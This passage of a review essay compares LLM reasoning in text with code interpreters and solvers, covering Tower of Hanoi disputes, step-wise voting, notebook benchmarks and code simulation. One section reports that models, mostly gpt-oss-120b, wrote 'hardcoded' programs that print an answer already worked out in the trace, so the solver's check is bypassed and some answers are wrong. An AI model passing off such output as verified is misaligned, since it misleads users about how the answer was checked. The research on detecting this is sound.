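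This explains failures with 15 or 20 disks but not with eight, where the moves take only about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also reported that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the arrangement that the previous moves had produced. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Neither output length nor the need to track the arrangement through a long text can explain this, so the model must have had trouble choosing the right move from the middle of a solution. When two copies of the model took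 turns and had to infer the arrangement from each other's moves, the trouble started at four disks. Most of these runs contained no illegal moves, but the copies moved disks back and forth without ever finishing.

Lawsen's other main objection, that some of the puzzles were impossible, was clearly right. Shojaee and colleagues also used a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents share a boat and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the first version of the paper counted the models' failures on it as errors. The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues point out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes just 11 crossings.

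Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that, on solvable versions of the puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably take 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which required up to 200 correct moves. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The larger boat allows a simple routine that the model can repeat, while the smaller one leaves very few workable sequences. So at least in this puzzle, the model struggled to find a plan rather than to carry out a long one.

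#### The same puzzles with an interpreter

Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were right, though there were only a few trials. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested this more systematically with two DeepSeek models and two versions of Qwen 3. Without an interpreter, none of the four models solved any Tower of Hanoi with nine or more disks. When they wrote Python and an interpreter ran it, all four solved every size tested, up to 13 disks, in all five attempts.

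Writing the program for this puzzle is a standard beginner's exercise, so the models probably knew it from training. In Checker Jumping, where red and blue pieces must swap sides along a row, the same four models failed every time, even with Python. Song and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 solved the river crossing puzzle in four of five attempts at every size, including sizes that have no solution with the boat they say they used, so their results on this puzzle are hard to interpret.

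Cases in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) show that a model with a Python interpreter still has to check whether its plan works. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes declared solvable river crossings "logically impossible". With Python, it simulated a plan for 20 pairs, found that the plan failed, and replaced it with one that worked. GPT-4o also had Python, but it ran a flawed plan and returned the invalid result without detecting the error. Khan and colleagues argue that *The Illusion of Thinking* measured the lack of tools rather than a limit of reasoning.

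Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test the models' own reasoning, and that a correct answer from a well-known program would reveal little about it. Both sides have a point, because they were asking different questions. Their results agree quite well on execution. These models could write a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi but could not carry it out in text for more than about a hundred moves.

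*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) puts the limit much lower. It reports that across twelve AI systems, accuracy on exact tasks collapsed beyond roughly 19 to 31 steps, that further training did not fix this, and that handing the work to a tool was far more reliable. That range can't apply to every kind of step, because Claude got through more than 100 moves in the Tower of Hanoi, gpt-oss-120b completed 196 tool calls, and one of GPT-5's plans in Corrêa and colleagues' test had 1,729 steps. How far a model gets evidently depends on how much it has to track at each step and whether it can read the current state directly.

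### A million steps with voting

If errors at single steps are rare and mostly random, repeating each step and comparing the answers should remove them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this for the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, and made no mistakes.

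Each move was a separate task. The prompt contained a strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new arrangement. The software then put that arrangement into the next prompt. The prompts didn't accumulate a transcript, so they didn't include the model's earlier mistakes, and the model didn't have to find its place in a long text.

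The strategy probably mattered as well. The best-known algorithm for this puzzle is recursive. It moves a smaller stack out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller stack back on top. A model using it must keep track of all the unfinished smaller stacks. With an even number of disks, a simpler rule also works. It alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A model following this rule needs to know only the current arrangement and the previous move. That may be one reason the strategy worked here, when an algorithm in the prompt had not helped the models Shojaee and colleagues tested.

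For each move, MAKER drew answers until one of them led every other by $k$ votes. Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins the vote is then

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

The table shows what this means for the full puzzle if $p$ is 99.9%.

| Required lead ($k$) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
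|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. But asking one call to produce many moves quickly becomes impractical, because two answers would rarely match exactly and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

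The formula also assumes that errors in different attempts are independent, which was only roughly true. The first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that had the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens, since both were often signs of confused reasoning. The error rate rose from around one in a thousand to around one in ten when answers ran past about 700 tokens.

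The Tower of Hanoi is close to an ideal case for this method. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, the full state fits in a few lines, and software can easily tell whether two answers are the same. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program would solve the puzzle in moments, but they used it to study how reliability scales. Most of them work at Cognizant, an IT services company, and they present MAKER as an alternative to building ever larger models. Voting is less promising on tasks without a known strategy, because it makes things worse at any step where the most common answer is wrong.

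### What an interpreter does not store

An interpreter protects only the state stored in it. In the MD5 experiment, the tools were exact, but the four words existed only in the transcript. If the tools had stored the words and exchanged them after each round, the most common error could not have happened. In MAKER, the model computed each new arrangement, but ordinary software stored it and passed it on.

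In data analysis, the interpreter does store most of the results. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 68 analysis tasks built from public notebooks on Kaggle, a website for data science. Each task is a series of about 33 requests, and the model answers them by writing Python in a notebook that keeps its variables from one request to the next. Later requests build on earlier ones, which came about 11 requests before on average. In request 18 of a task about Netflix, the model has to work out what would happen if the cutoff for a long film were different, without changing the main analysis. In request 24, it has to return to a set of scores from request 12, before the analysis added a penalty.

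Suppose the notebook contains these lines:

```python
cutoff = 100
long_films = films[films["minutes"] >= cutoff]
```

A user asks what the result would be with a cutoff of 120 minutes. The model changes the first line, runs both lines again and answers correctly. But `long_films` now contains the films of 120 minutes or more, and every later request that uses it gets a wrong result, with no error message. The interpreter has stored the variable correctly, but only the conversation records that the change was supposed to be temporary.

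Xu and colleagues tested five models in spring 2026, and their average accuracy ranged from 31.97% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 48.45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last. Not all of that drop comes from losing track of state, since later requests also tend to combine more earlier results. On a sample of the tasks, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, scored only 4.38 points higher than Gemini with its simpler setup.

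Xu and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by cause. Errors specific to long tasks made up 52% (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of the total. The largest group was cascades, where the model handled the current request correctly but started from an earlier wrong result. Errors in managing the state, such as using the wrong version of a table or failing to restore an old one, were the next largest. Failures to recall earlier information were less common. The models could usually find what they needed in the history but often used the wrong version.

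These shares overstate how often the models lost the state, because one bad table early in a task can cause ten wrong answers later, each counted as a cascade. The user still gets all ten wrong answers, though. The models also took fewer steps per request as a task went on, so they had fewer chances to notice an early mistake.

If the notebook preserves mistakes, erasing it might help. Xu and colleagues tested this by clearing all the variables once during each task, so that the model had to rebuild them from the conversation. Accuracy improved slightly where it had been below 70% without the reset, but fell substantially where it had been higher. They interpret this as a trade-off between clearing out errors and losing good work. However, the small improvement may be partly an artefact. They grouped the tasks by their scores in one run and compared these with a second run, and low scores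 tend to rise on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. High scores tend to fall for the same reason, but a substantial fall is harder to explain by chance, so most of the models probably did rely on their stored variables.

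## Whether the gain comes from writing code or from running it

When a model writes a program instead of reasoning in sentences, its steps are in code, and an interpreter carries them out instead of the model. Either difference could explain a higher score. Writing code might improve the model's reasoning, because the model has to name every quantity and state every operation exactly. Or the whole gain might come from the interpreter, which doesn't make arithmetic errors or lose track of a step.

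A third condition, in which the model writes a program and then works out in text what it would print, can separate the two explanations. Sprague and colleagues (2024) included a similar condition, but the software in their tool setting may have run different plans from the ones the models worked through. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, avoided this problem by running the same program in software that the model worked through in text.

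### The same program, simulated and run

Tong and colleagues compared three routes a model can take to solve a problem such as 378 × 64. On the text route, the model works through the multiplication in sentences and may not write code. On the simulation route, it writes `print(378 * 64)` and works out the result itself. On the execution route, Python runs the same line. The code states the task precisely, but a model simulating it still has to do the multiplication.

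The test had 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, string matching, paths through networks and hard optimization problems. Six models attempted each problem three times by each route, for 20,034 attempts per route. Accuracy was 17.21% in text, 17.37% with simulated code and 48.84% with executed code.

The difference between text and simulation was 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.61. Because the interval includes only small differences, the result is fairly good evidence that notation had almost no average effect on these tasks.

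Tong and colleagues also compared simulation and execution case by case, since both used the same programs. Execution gave the right answer where simulation failed in 33.08% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.61%.

### When simulating a program could be better

A simple formula describes this comparison. Let $c$ be the chance that a program returns the right answer when it runs, and $e$ the chance that the model gets a wrong answer when it simulates such a program. Let $r$ be the chance that the model reaches the right answer even though the program does not return it. The error rates are then

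$$\text{execution: } 1 - c \qquad\qquad \text{simulation: } ce + (1-c)(1-r)$$

and simulation's extra error is

$$ce - (1-c)r$$

The first term is what the model loses by making mistakes on good programs. The second is what it gains by recovering from bad ones, for example by rejecting an absurd result or by ignoring the program and solving the problem directly. The formula needs no special assumptions about the model because it only counts the cases where the two routes differ.

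In the experiment, $c$ was 48.84% and $ce$ was 33.08%, so the models incorrectly simulated about 68% of the correct programs. They reached the right answer from only about 3% of the failed programs. Some of those recoveries had little to do with repairing a bad plan, since a program with a misplaced bracket fails in Python but is easy for a model to follow.

With the same programs and the same recoveries, simulation would overtake execution if $e$ fell below about 3.3%. That is far below 68%, but training can reduce $e$. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models on step-by-step explanations of real program runs and then rewarded them for predicting outputs correctly. On one set of solutions to programming contest problems, the share of outputs that the code world model CWM predicted correctly rose from 57.7% to 80.2%. An error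 rate of about 20% is still much too high for simulation to replace an interpreter where one is available. Because running code can be slow or require a complicated setup, Maimon and colleagues also had models simulate their own candidate solutions on sample tests and submit the one that seemed to pass most often, which raised accuracy by up to 5.5 points.

### The argument that notation adds nothing

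Tong and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why code should be at least as good as language when the same model carries out both. They divide a written solution into a core, $B$, which determines the answer, and surface details, $U$, which don't. In a multiplication, the core is the two numbers and the operation, while the surface details include variable names and the choice between "multiply" and "take the product".

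The model of the reader is linear. It predicts the answer from the core with weights $a$ and from the surface with weights $v$. The true answer depends only on the core, plus random noise. With a single surface detail, the expected squared error is

$$R = R_{\text{core}}(a) + v^2\,\mathrm{Var}(U)$$

The second term is a penalty for relying on irrelevant surface variation. Tong and colleagues assume that language has all the surface variation of code plus some extra, which averages to zero and contains no information about the answer. The variance of $U$ is therefore at least as large for language. If it is 1 for code and 1.5 for language, a predictor with $v = 0.2$ has a penalty of 0.04 with code and 0.06 with language. A predictor that ignores the surface has no penalty with either, so the theorem proves only that code is never worse.

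The assumptions already contain most of this conclusion. The argument assumes that the program and the written reasoning have the same core, so it does not apply to a model that misreads a problem more often in Python than in prose, as models probably did on GSM8K. It also excludes the possibility that ordinary sentences help a model find the right method. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may fail and present the theory mainly as a source of intuition.

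Tong and colleagues tested the claim that programs contain the same information as written reasoning by having models translate programs back into ordinary language. A model then received the question alone, with its original written reasoning, or with the translated program. Both kinds of reasoning helped, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. In the more detailed results for Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the translation did worse than the original reasoning with every number of translated examples tested in the translator's prompt. With five examples, accuracy was 32.7% with the question alone, 50.0% with the translation and 55.7% with the original reasoning. Either the programs or the translator had lost something useful, so the experiment supports the claim only weakly.

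### Which tasks and models produced the result

The gap between simulation and execution varied greatly by task. The table groups the tasks by how the number of operations grows with input size $n$ and gives accuracy in percent.

| Growth and typical tasks | Problems | Text | Code, simulated | Code, run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: arithmetic | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| $\log n$: binary search | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
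| $n$: selection, string matching | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| $n^2$: dynamic programming, sorting, graphs | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| $n \log n$, $n^2 \log n$, $n^3$: scheduling, sorting, shortest paths | 106 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NP-hard: integer programs, route planning | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |

Within tasks, text and simulation also fell further behind execution as the problems got larger. *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and Torre, 2024) had already found that models simulate a routine less accurately the more computation it requires.

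The row of zeros probably comes from how the benchmark stated these tasks or checked their answers, since sorting a list takes one line of Python. Six models made 1,908 attempts at these 106 problems on each route, and none succeeded, even when Python ran the code. These problems don't favour any route, but they make all three look worse than they are.

More than half of the execution route's lead came from the NP-hard problems. Programs could use PuLP, a package that passes optimization problems to a solver. A line that calls a solver gives a model no steps to imitate, so to simulate it the model must find the best solution unaided. Running such a program hands the search as well as the calculation to the solver, much as running a Z3 program does. Tong and colleagues don't report how many programs used PuLP. The arithmetic problems, where execution led by 39 points, are cleaner evidence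 about calculation alone.

All six models in the main experiment did far better when Python ran their code:

| Model | Text | Code, simulated | Code, run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 18.1 | 51.8 |
| Codestral | 15.0 | 15.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 12.9 | 49.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7 | 13.2 | 42.1 |

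Codestral, which specializes in code, did about one point better when it simulated a program than when it reasoned in text, and GPT-4o mini did about one point worse. Running the program in Python led by 24 to 37 points. Programs that failed usually ran but returned a wrong answer, which is also the common pattern among formalization errors.

None of these models was among the strongest of 2026. Tong and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 350 of the problems, and report that execution was still more accurate. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in text, 41.4% with simulation and 54.0% with execution, a much smaller gap than in the main experiment.

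Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7% in text, 73.4% with simulation and 77.5% with execution, but these percentages have different denominators. Every response had to be in JSON, a strict data format, and the accuracies apparently leave out responses that software could not read. Opus got 174 of 330 right in text, 116 of 158 with simulation and 107 of 138 with execution. Out of all 350 problems, that is 50%, 33% and 31%, so the order reverses. The order of text and execution also reverses for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that solved 167 of 350 problems in text and 159 of 284 with execution.

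Neither excluding unreadable responses nor counting them as errors is clearly right. Excluding them may remove the harder problems, while counting them as errors penalizes a model for its formatting. For GPT-5.4, code execution beats text either way, by 11 points if unreadable responses are excluded and by 7 if they count as wrong. The results for Opus don't support a conclusion in either direction.

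The format may also have contributed to the low scores in text. A model had to put its reasoning into a field of the JSON response, which is an unusual way to work through a long calculation. The experiment is strong evidence about smaller models under these conditions, but much weaker evidence about how a leading reasoning model performs with a free-form trace.

### Notation that helps without an interpreter

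Other experiments have found that notation can help on its own. Leang, Gema and Cohen (2024), in *CoMAT*, had models rewrite a mathematical question in symbols before solving it in text. In their example, a concert sells all 50,000 of its tickets for $6.5 million. VIP tickets cost $250 and regular ones $100, and the question is how many VIP tickets it sold. The model first defines $v$ and $r$ and writes

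$$v + r = 50{,}000, \qquad 250v + 100r = 6{,}500{,}000$$

It then replaces $r$ with $50{,}000 - v$, which leaves $150v = 1{,}500{,}000$ and $v = 10{,}000$. The method is close to that of He-Yueya and colleagues, except that the model solves the equations itself.

Averaged over four models, CoMAT beat ordinary chain-of-thought on six of seven benchmarks. On a set of olympiad problems in English, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 21.3% to 29.5%, but GPT-4o did slightly worse. Qwen2-72B fell from 79.1% to 72.4% on a set of algebra word problems.

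Some of the gains also rest on little evidence. The average gain on the mathematical part of an MMLU variant was 4.5 points, but over 80% of it came from one model, Qwen2-7B. That model's score on this part, 79.80%, is identical to its GSM8K score in the neighbouring column, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. GPT-4o gained eight points on Chinese university entrance questions, but nearly all the scores are consistent with a set of only 49 questions, in which case the gain would be four more right answers.

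It is also unclear whether the symbols caused the gain. The CoMAT prompt gave the model a procedure in stages, while the chain-of-thought prompt gave it only an instruction to think step by step. When Leang and colleagues removed the stage that defines the variables, accuracy fell by 6.9 points. When they removed both that stage and the next, which writes the equations, it fell by only 2.4 points. If the notation had caused the gain, removing both stages should have lowered accuracy more than removing one.

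*Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025) provides better evidence, because both methods it compares had worked examples. In the symbolic method, the premises of a logic problem were numbered, and at each step the model wrote which rule it was applying to which facts, what followed, and an updated list of everything known so far. On ProofWriter, this beat ordinary chain-of-thought by 15 points for Qwen3-8B, 21 for Qwen3-14B and 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. It also helped on PrOntoQA and on puzzles about the order of objects.

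The symbolic version did not help on FOLIO. According to Nguyen and colleagues, ordinary chain-of-thought used outside knowledge there, such as the fact that Djokovic is a famous athlete, while the symbolic version kept to the stated premises. So the symbolic version may have done worse partly because it was stricter than the benchmark rewards.

This notation probably helps mainly because it lists the known facts. The model can use the list to see where it is in the deduction and which conclusions it has already drawn, information that may be scattered in an ordinary paragraph. If so, the notation would reduce errors in state tracking. A model simulating a program can write down the variables in the same way, but writing the program doesn't require it to.

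### Letting the model run only what Python cannot

*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) combined both kinds of execution in one program. Its example asks how many fruits somebody has, given an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The model writes a program that goes through the list and calls an undefined function, `is_fruit(object)`. Python runs each line it can. When a line causes an error, the language model receives the program and the current variables and writes what their values should be after that line. Python then continues. The model classifies each item as a fruit or not, and Python adds the fruit counts, 1, 2, 1 and 3, to get 7.

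The experiments also tested versions in which either Python or the model ran all the code. The table shows accuracy in percent for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The first two columns divide BIG-Bench Hard into algorithmic and language tasks.

| Method | Algorithmic | Language | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 71 | 74 | 63 |
| Code, simulated with all variables written out | 58 | 68 | 45 |
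| Code, run by Python alone | 80 | 18 | 71 |
| Chain of Code | 95 | 74 | 71 |

For this older model, code was a worse notation than sentences. On GSM8K, the model scored 18 points lower when it simulated a program than when it used chain-of-thought, and 8 points higher than chain-of-thought when the program was run. Without the written variables, simulation reached only 22%. Newer models seem to have closed the gap, since Tong and colleagues found that simulated code and sentences did equally well.

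Python alone failed on most language tasks because it can't judge sarcasm or recommend a film. Chain of Code matched chain-of-thought on those tasks on average, so the program didn't help. On a task of judging whether a changed name is funny, Chain of Code scored 55% and chain-of-thought scored 70%.

The prompts account for much of the 24-point gain on algorithmic tasks. In five tasks that Python could run completely, every question needed the same program, which the researchers had included in the prompt's examples. The model only had to insert new values, and Chain of Code scored 100%, compared with 61% for chain-of-thought. In other tasks that Python could run completely, the model had to write a new program for each question. There, Chain of Code scored 89%, while chain-of-thought and Python alone each scored 84%.

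The gain was also smaller with a better model. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 88% over the whole benchmark with chain-of-thought and 91% with Chain of Code. For a question that mixes judgement with counting, it still makes sense to have the model judge and the interpreter count, but wrong answers from `is_fruit` can make the total wrong.

### Programs written after the problem is solved

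Reasoning models often do calculations themselves even when they write a program, although these comparisons assume they leave the work to the interpreter. *CoRT* (2025) reports that models with a code interpreter tend to begin difficult calculations in text and use code only to verify them, and that they also recheck the code's results by hand. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports the same habits. To correct them, both papers inserted hints into the traces at these points, such as a reminder that Python could do a tedious calculation, and trained models on the corrected traces. *CoRT* still let models check the logic of their code, which is sensible.

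In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a problem models solve before they write the program. They call text in the trace solver-like if it assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns. In the seating puzzle, writing that Ann must be in chair 1 is solver-like, while deciding that each person gets a number from 1 to 3 is part of formalizing the problem.

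The data were 2,000 traces and programs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.8-27B. The problems were calendar scheduling, planning meetings around a city, logic grids and block stacking, with 100 of each. The models wrote either Python or a formal description for a solver or planner. The prompts told the models to let the program solve the problem instead of solving it in prose, except for block stacking in PDDL. Gemma 4 labelled every paragraph of the traces, and in a check its labels matched a human's on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

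Solver-like text appeared in 85% of the traces and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the traces, it reached a complete answer. On the meeting problems, the average amount of solver-like text rose from 3,873 tokens for the smallest third of the problems to 10,971 for the largest third, so the models searched more on the problems where a solver would be most useful. They also searched more when writing Python than when writing Z3, especially on the meeting problems, where a Python program has to search through the possible orders of the visits itself.

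Most of the solver-like work in the traces was redundant. About 9% of the programs that ran took something from the answer in the trace. The rest searched for a solution themselves, and when both the trace and the program gave a full answer, the two matched in 88% of cases. On the same problem, the amount of solver-like text was not associated with accuracy. Working through a problem in the trace may still help a model write code that runs, since 25% of the programs failed to run when the trace contained no solver-like text, compared with 12% otherwise.

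### What remains of the solver's guarantee

The 163 programs that relied on the trace did so in different ways. Of these, 47 were hardcoded, which means that they printed an answer without computing it. For the meeting between James and John, whose only free hour is 13:30 to 14:30, a hardcoded program would be

```python
print(13.5, 14.5)
```

Another 88 fixed some decisions and computed the rest, such as the times of a trip whose order the model had already chosen. The other 28 did search, but the model had set a preference or search order that would lead to the answer it had predicted.

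A solver's guarantee covers only the constraints it receives. A hardcoded program contains no constraints, so its answer is only as reliable as the reasoning in the trace. If the model fixes some of the decisions itself, the guarantee is narrower. For example, if the model has fixed the order of the visits and the program finds no possible trip, another order might still work. If the program finds the trip that meets the most friends, that trip is the best only for that order.

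Checking only the output cannot distinguish programs that hardcode an answer from programs that search for one. All 26 programs that hardcoded a correct answer passed. When the answer in the trace was wrong, none of the 19 hardcoded programs was right, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently. The hardcoded programs failed almost by definition, since they printed the wrong answer. It is more worrying that 19 of the 45 hardcoded answers that could be checked were wrong. Nearly all the hardcoded programs came from gpt-oss-120b on the meeting problems in Python, so this rate does not apply to formalizers in general.

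Searching independently is also less of a check than it may seem. Of the 84 independent programs, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the trace, perhaps because the model had misread a rule in the same way both times. (The judge may also have missed some programs that copied from the trace in subtle ways.)

Warning the models not to solve the problem first reduced the solver-like share of the traces by only about a quarter. The number of hardcoded meeting programs by gpt-oss-120b fell from 40 to 0 with one version of the warning and to 1 with the other. Programs with a fixed order of visits remained, going from 11 to 15 and 7, respectively.

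Hiding the values worked much better. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues replaced every name, time, place and duration with a placeholder, so that a person might be busy "from T4 to T1". The placeholders were numbered in random order so that the numbers didn't reveal which time came first. The program had to express the rules with these placeholders and received the real values only when it ran. This cut solver-like tokens by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, although the confidence interval includes a small loss. For gpt-oss-120b on the meeting problems in Python, accuracy rose from 66% to 82%, partly because the model could no longer copy wrong answers into its programs.

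Total reasoning tokens fell by 31% for gpt-oss-120b but grew by 54% for Qwen, whose longest traces included reasoning about possible problems with values it couldn't see, such as an appointment ending at midnight. The researchers tested placeholders only on calendar and meeting problems, where the values are easy to separate from the rules. In a logic puzzle or a legal question, much of the difficulty may be in deciding what the values are.

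Placeholders ensure that the answer comes from running the program, which restores the solver's guarantee for the constraints in that program, but those constraints may still be wrong. If a model translates "not after 9:30" into a limit on when a meeting starts instead of when it ends, it will write the same wrong rule with T1 in place of 9:30.

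## Which problems favour a solver or interpreter, and which favour text

Whether a solver or text is the better method for a problem depends largely on how many chances for error each one has. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose a model translates a problem correctly with probability $q$, after which the solver makes no mistakes, and carries out each of $n$ steps in text correctly with probability $p$. The solver is then more likely to be right when

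$$q > p^n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > \frac{\ln q}{\ln p}$$

For $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.999$, this is $-0.1054 / -0.0010005$, or about 105 steps. The table gives the crossing point for other values.

| Correct translations | Step accuracy 99% | Step accuracy 99.9% | Step accuracy 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22 | 223 | 2,231 |
| 90% | 10 | 105 | 1,054 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Cutting the per-step error rate of text reasoning to a tenth makes the problem length at which a solver becomes more accurate about ten times longer. Improving the translator's accuracy from 90% to 99% shortens that length by about the same factor.

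The table treats $q$ as fixed, but longer problems usually have more rules to translate. If a model translates each of $m$ rules correctly with probability $r$, then $q = r^m$, and for high accuracies the solver wins roughly when

$$n(1-p) > m(1-r)$$

The left side is the expected number of errors in the text, and the right side is the expected number in the translation. With $r$ at 99.5% and $p$ at 99.9%, the solver has the advantage only if the problem takes more than about five steps per rule. The advantage therefore depends on the number of steps per rule, not on length alone. A sentence in a word problem often leads to a single calculation, while a dozen clues in a logic puzzle can lead to hundreds of trial placements.

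### Puzzles, word problems and ordinary sentences

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared the methods on both kinds of problem. GPT-4o either reasoned in text or wrote a program in Python or in Prolog, a logic programming language. The programs could use libraries that solve equations or constraints, and the model could rewrite a program up to ten times after a syntax error. These are the scores in percent when the prompt contained no worked example:

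| Problems | Text | Python | Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.7 | 85.8 |
| GSM8K reversed (the answer is given, an input is hidden) | 90.3 | 87.6 | 76.2 |
| GSM8K-Hard (large numbers) | 69.1 | 75.7 | 71.3 |
| Logic grids | 28.2 | 38.1 | 28.9 |
| EntailmentBank (science statements) | 81.8 | not tested | 27.4 |

He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem states most of what is needed to solve it but has a large search space. Text did better on shallow deductions and on problems where the model had to supply commonsense rules. On EntailmentBank, the Prolog programs often lacked such rules or failed to capture sentences with several clauses.

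The size of the EntailmentBank gap is less certain because scores depended heavily on the prompt. Without an example, GPT-4o tended to write step-by-step code that skipped deductions. Adding one example that turned each clue into one constraint raised its score on the logic grids from 38.1% to 71.7% in Python and from 28.9% to 58.8% in Prolog. He and Wang did not test such an example on EntailmentBank.

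The logic grids also show how each method's performance changes with puzzle size. In these puzzles, each house has one value of each feature, such as its owner's name or favourite colour. With $H$ houses and $F$ features, there are $(H!)^F$ arrangements. He and Wang took the text scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then the top model on the puzzles' public leaderboard.

| Houses and features | Arrangements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text | GPT-4o, Python |
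|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 and 3 | 216 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| 4 and 4 | 331,776 | 10 | 75 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 billion | 0 | 42.5 |
| 6 and 6 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0 | 12.5 |

The fall in Python's accuracy from 100% to 12.5% fits the expectation that $q$ drops as the number of clues grows, but bad translations may not be the only cause. With five houses, the Prolog programs' accuracy fell from 75% with three features to 0% with four, while GPT-4o's Python programs still solved 62.5% of the same puzzles. The Prolog search probably did not finish in time, since it seems unlikely that GPT-4o would lose its ability to translate so abruptly.

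Reasoning models have since raised the problem size at which a solver starts to beat text. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026), o4-mini solved 88.7% of 100 very large grid puzzles in text. On a new set with up to 12 houses and 12 features, it solved only 34.0% in text, compared with 76.7% when it wrote constraints for a solver.

### Long deductions

A logical deduction usually applies about one rule per step, so a longer deduction needs more translation as well as more reasoning. By the formula above, extra length should lower both methods' scores without changing which one scores higher.

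*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026, *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*) compared the two methods. It allowed one translation and one solver run per problem, and scored a translation that didn't run as a random guess. On three older benchmarks with deductions of at most about five steps, the solver added less than one point on average for four strong models. On ProofWriter, LINC had once led chain-of-thought by 26 points with GPT-4, but GPT-5 scored 98.6% in text and 98.7% with a solver.

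They then generated problems that needed up to 17 steps, each with the answer "true", "false" or "uncertain". The last two columns of the table are calculated from their scores for each answer and leave out the problems whose correct answer was "uncertain".

| Steps | Text | Solver | Text, true or false only | Solver, true or false only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 93 | 94 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 83 | 85 |
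| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 67 | 75 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 51 | 63 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 | 36 | 57 |

The solver pulls ahead on problems longer than five steps, and its lead keeps growing with length. But both methods are much weaker on the longest problems than you would expect from their overall scores. When the correct answer is "uncertain", either method can fail and still be marked correct, because a model that loses track of a proof can easily end up giving that answer, and so can a solver that never received one of the rules.

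The solver itself is as reliable at 17 steps as at two, so the decline in accuracy comes from the translations it is given. Wang and colleagues found that models had growing trouble defining predicates and reusing them consistently. If one rule uses `calm` and another uses `feels_calm`, a solver treats them as unrelated. When the researchers sorted all their generated problems by number of rules, accuracy with the solver fell from 90.9% in the group with the fewest rules to 75.7% in the group with the most. Accuracy with text reasoning fell further, from 89.0% to 65.1%.

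Four language models classified 169 wrong answers that GPT-5 gave when reasoning in text. They attributed 76% to failures of logic, meaning bad inferences or misread premises, and 18% to invented facts. The rest were empty or incoherent.

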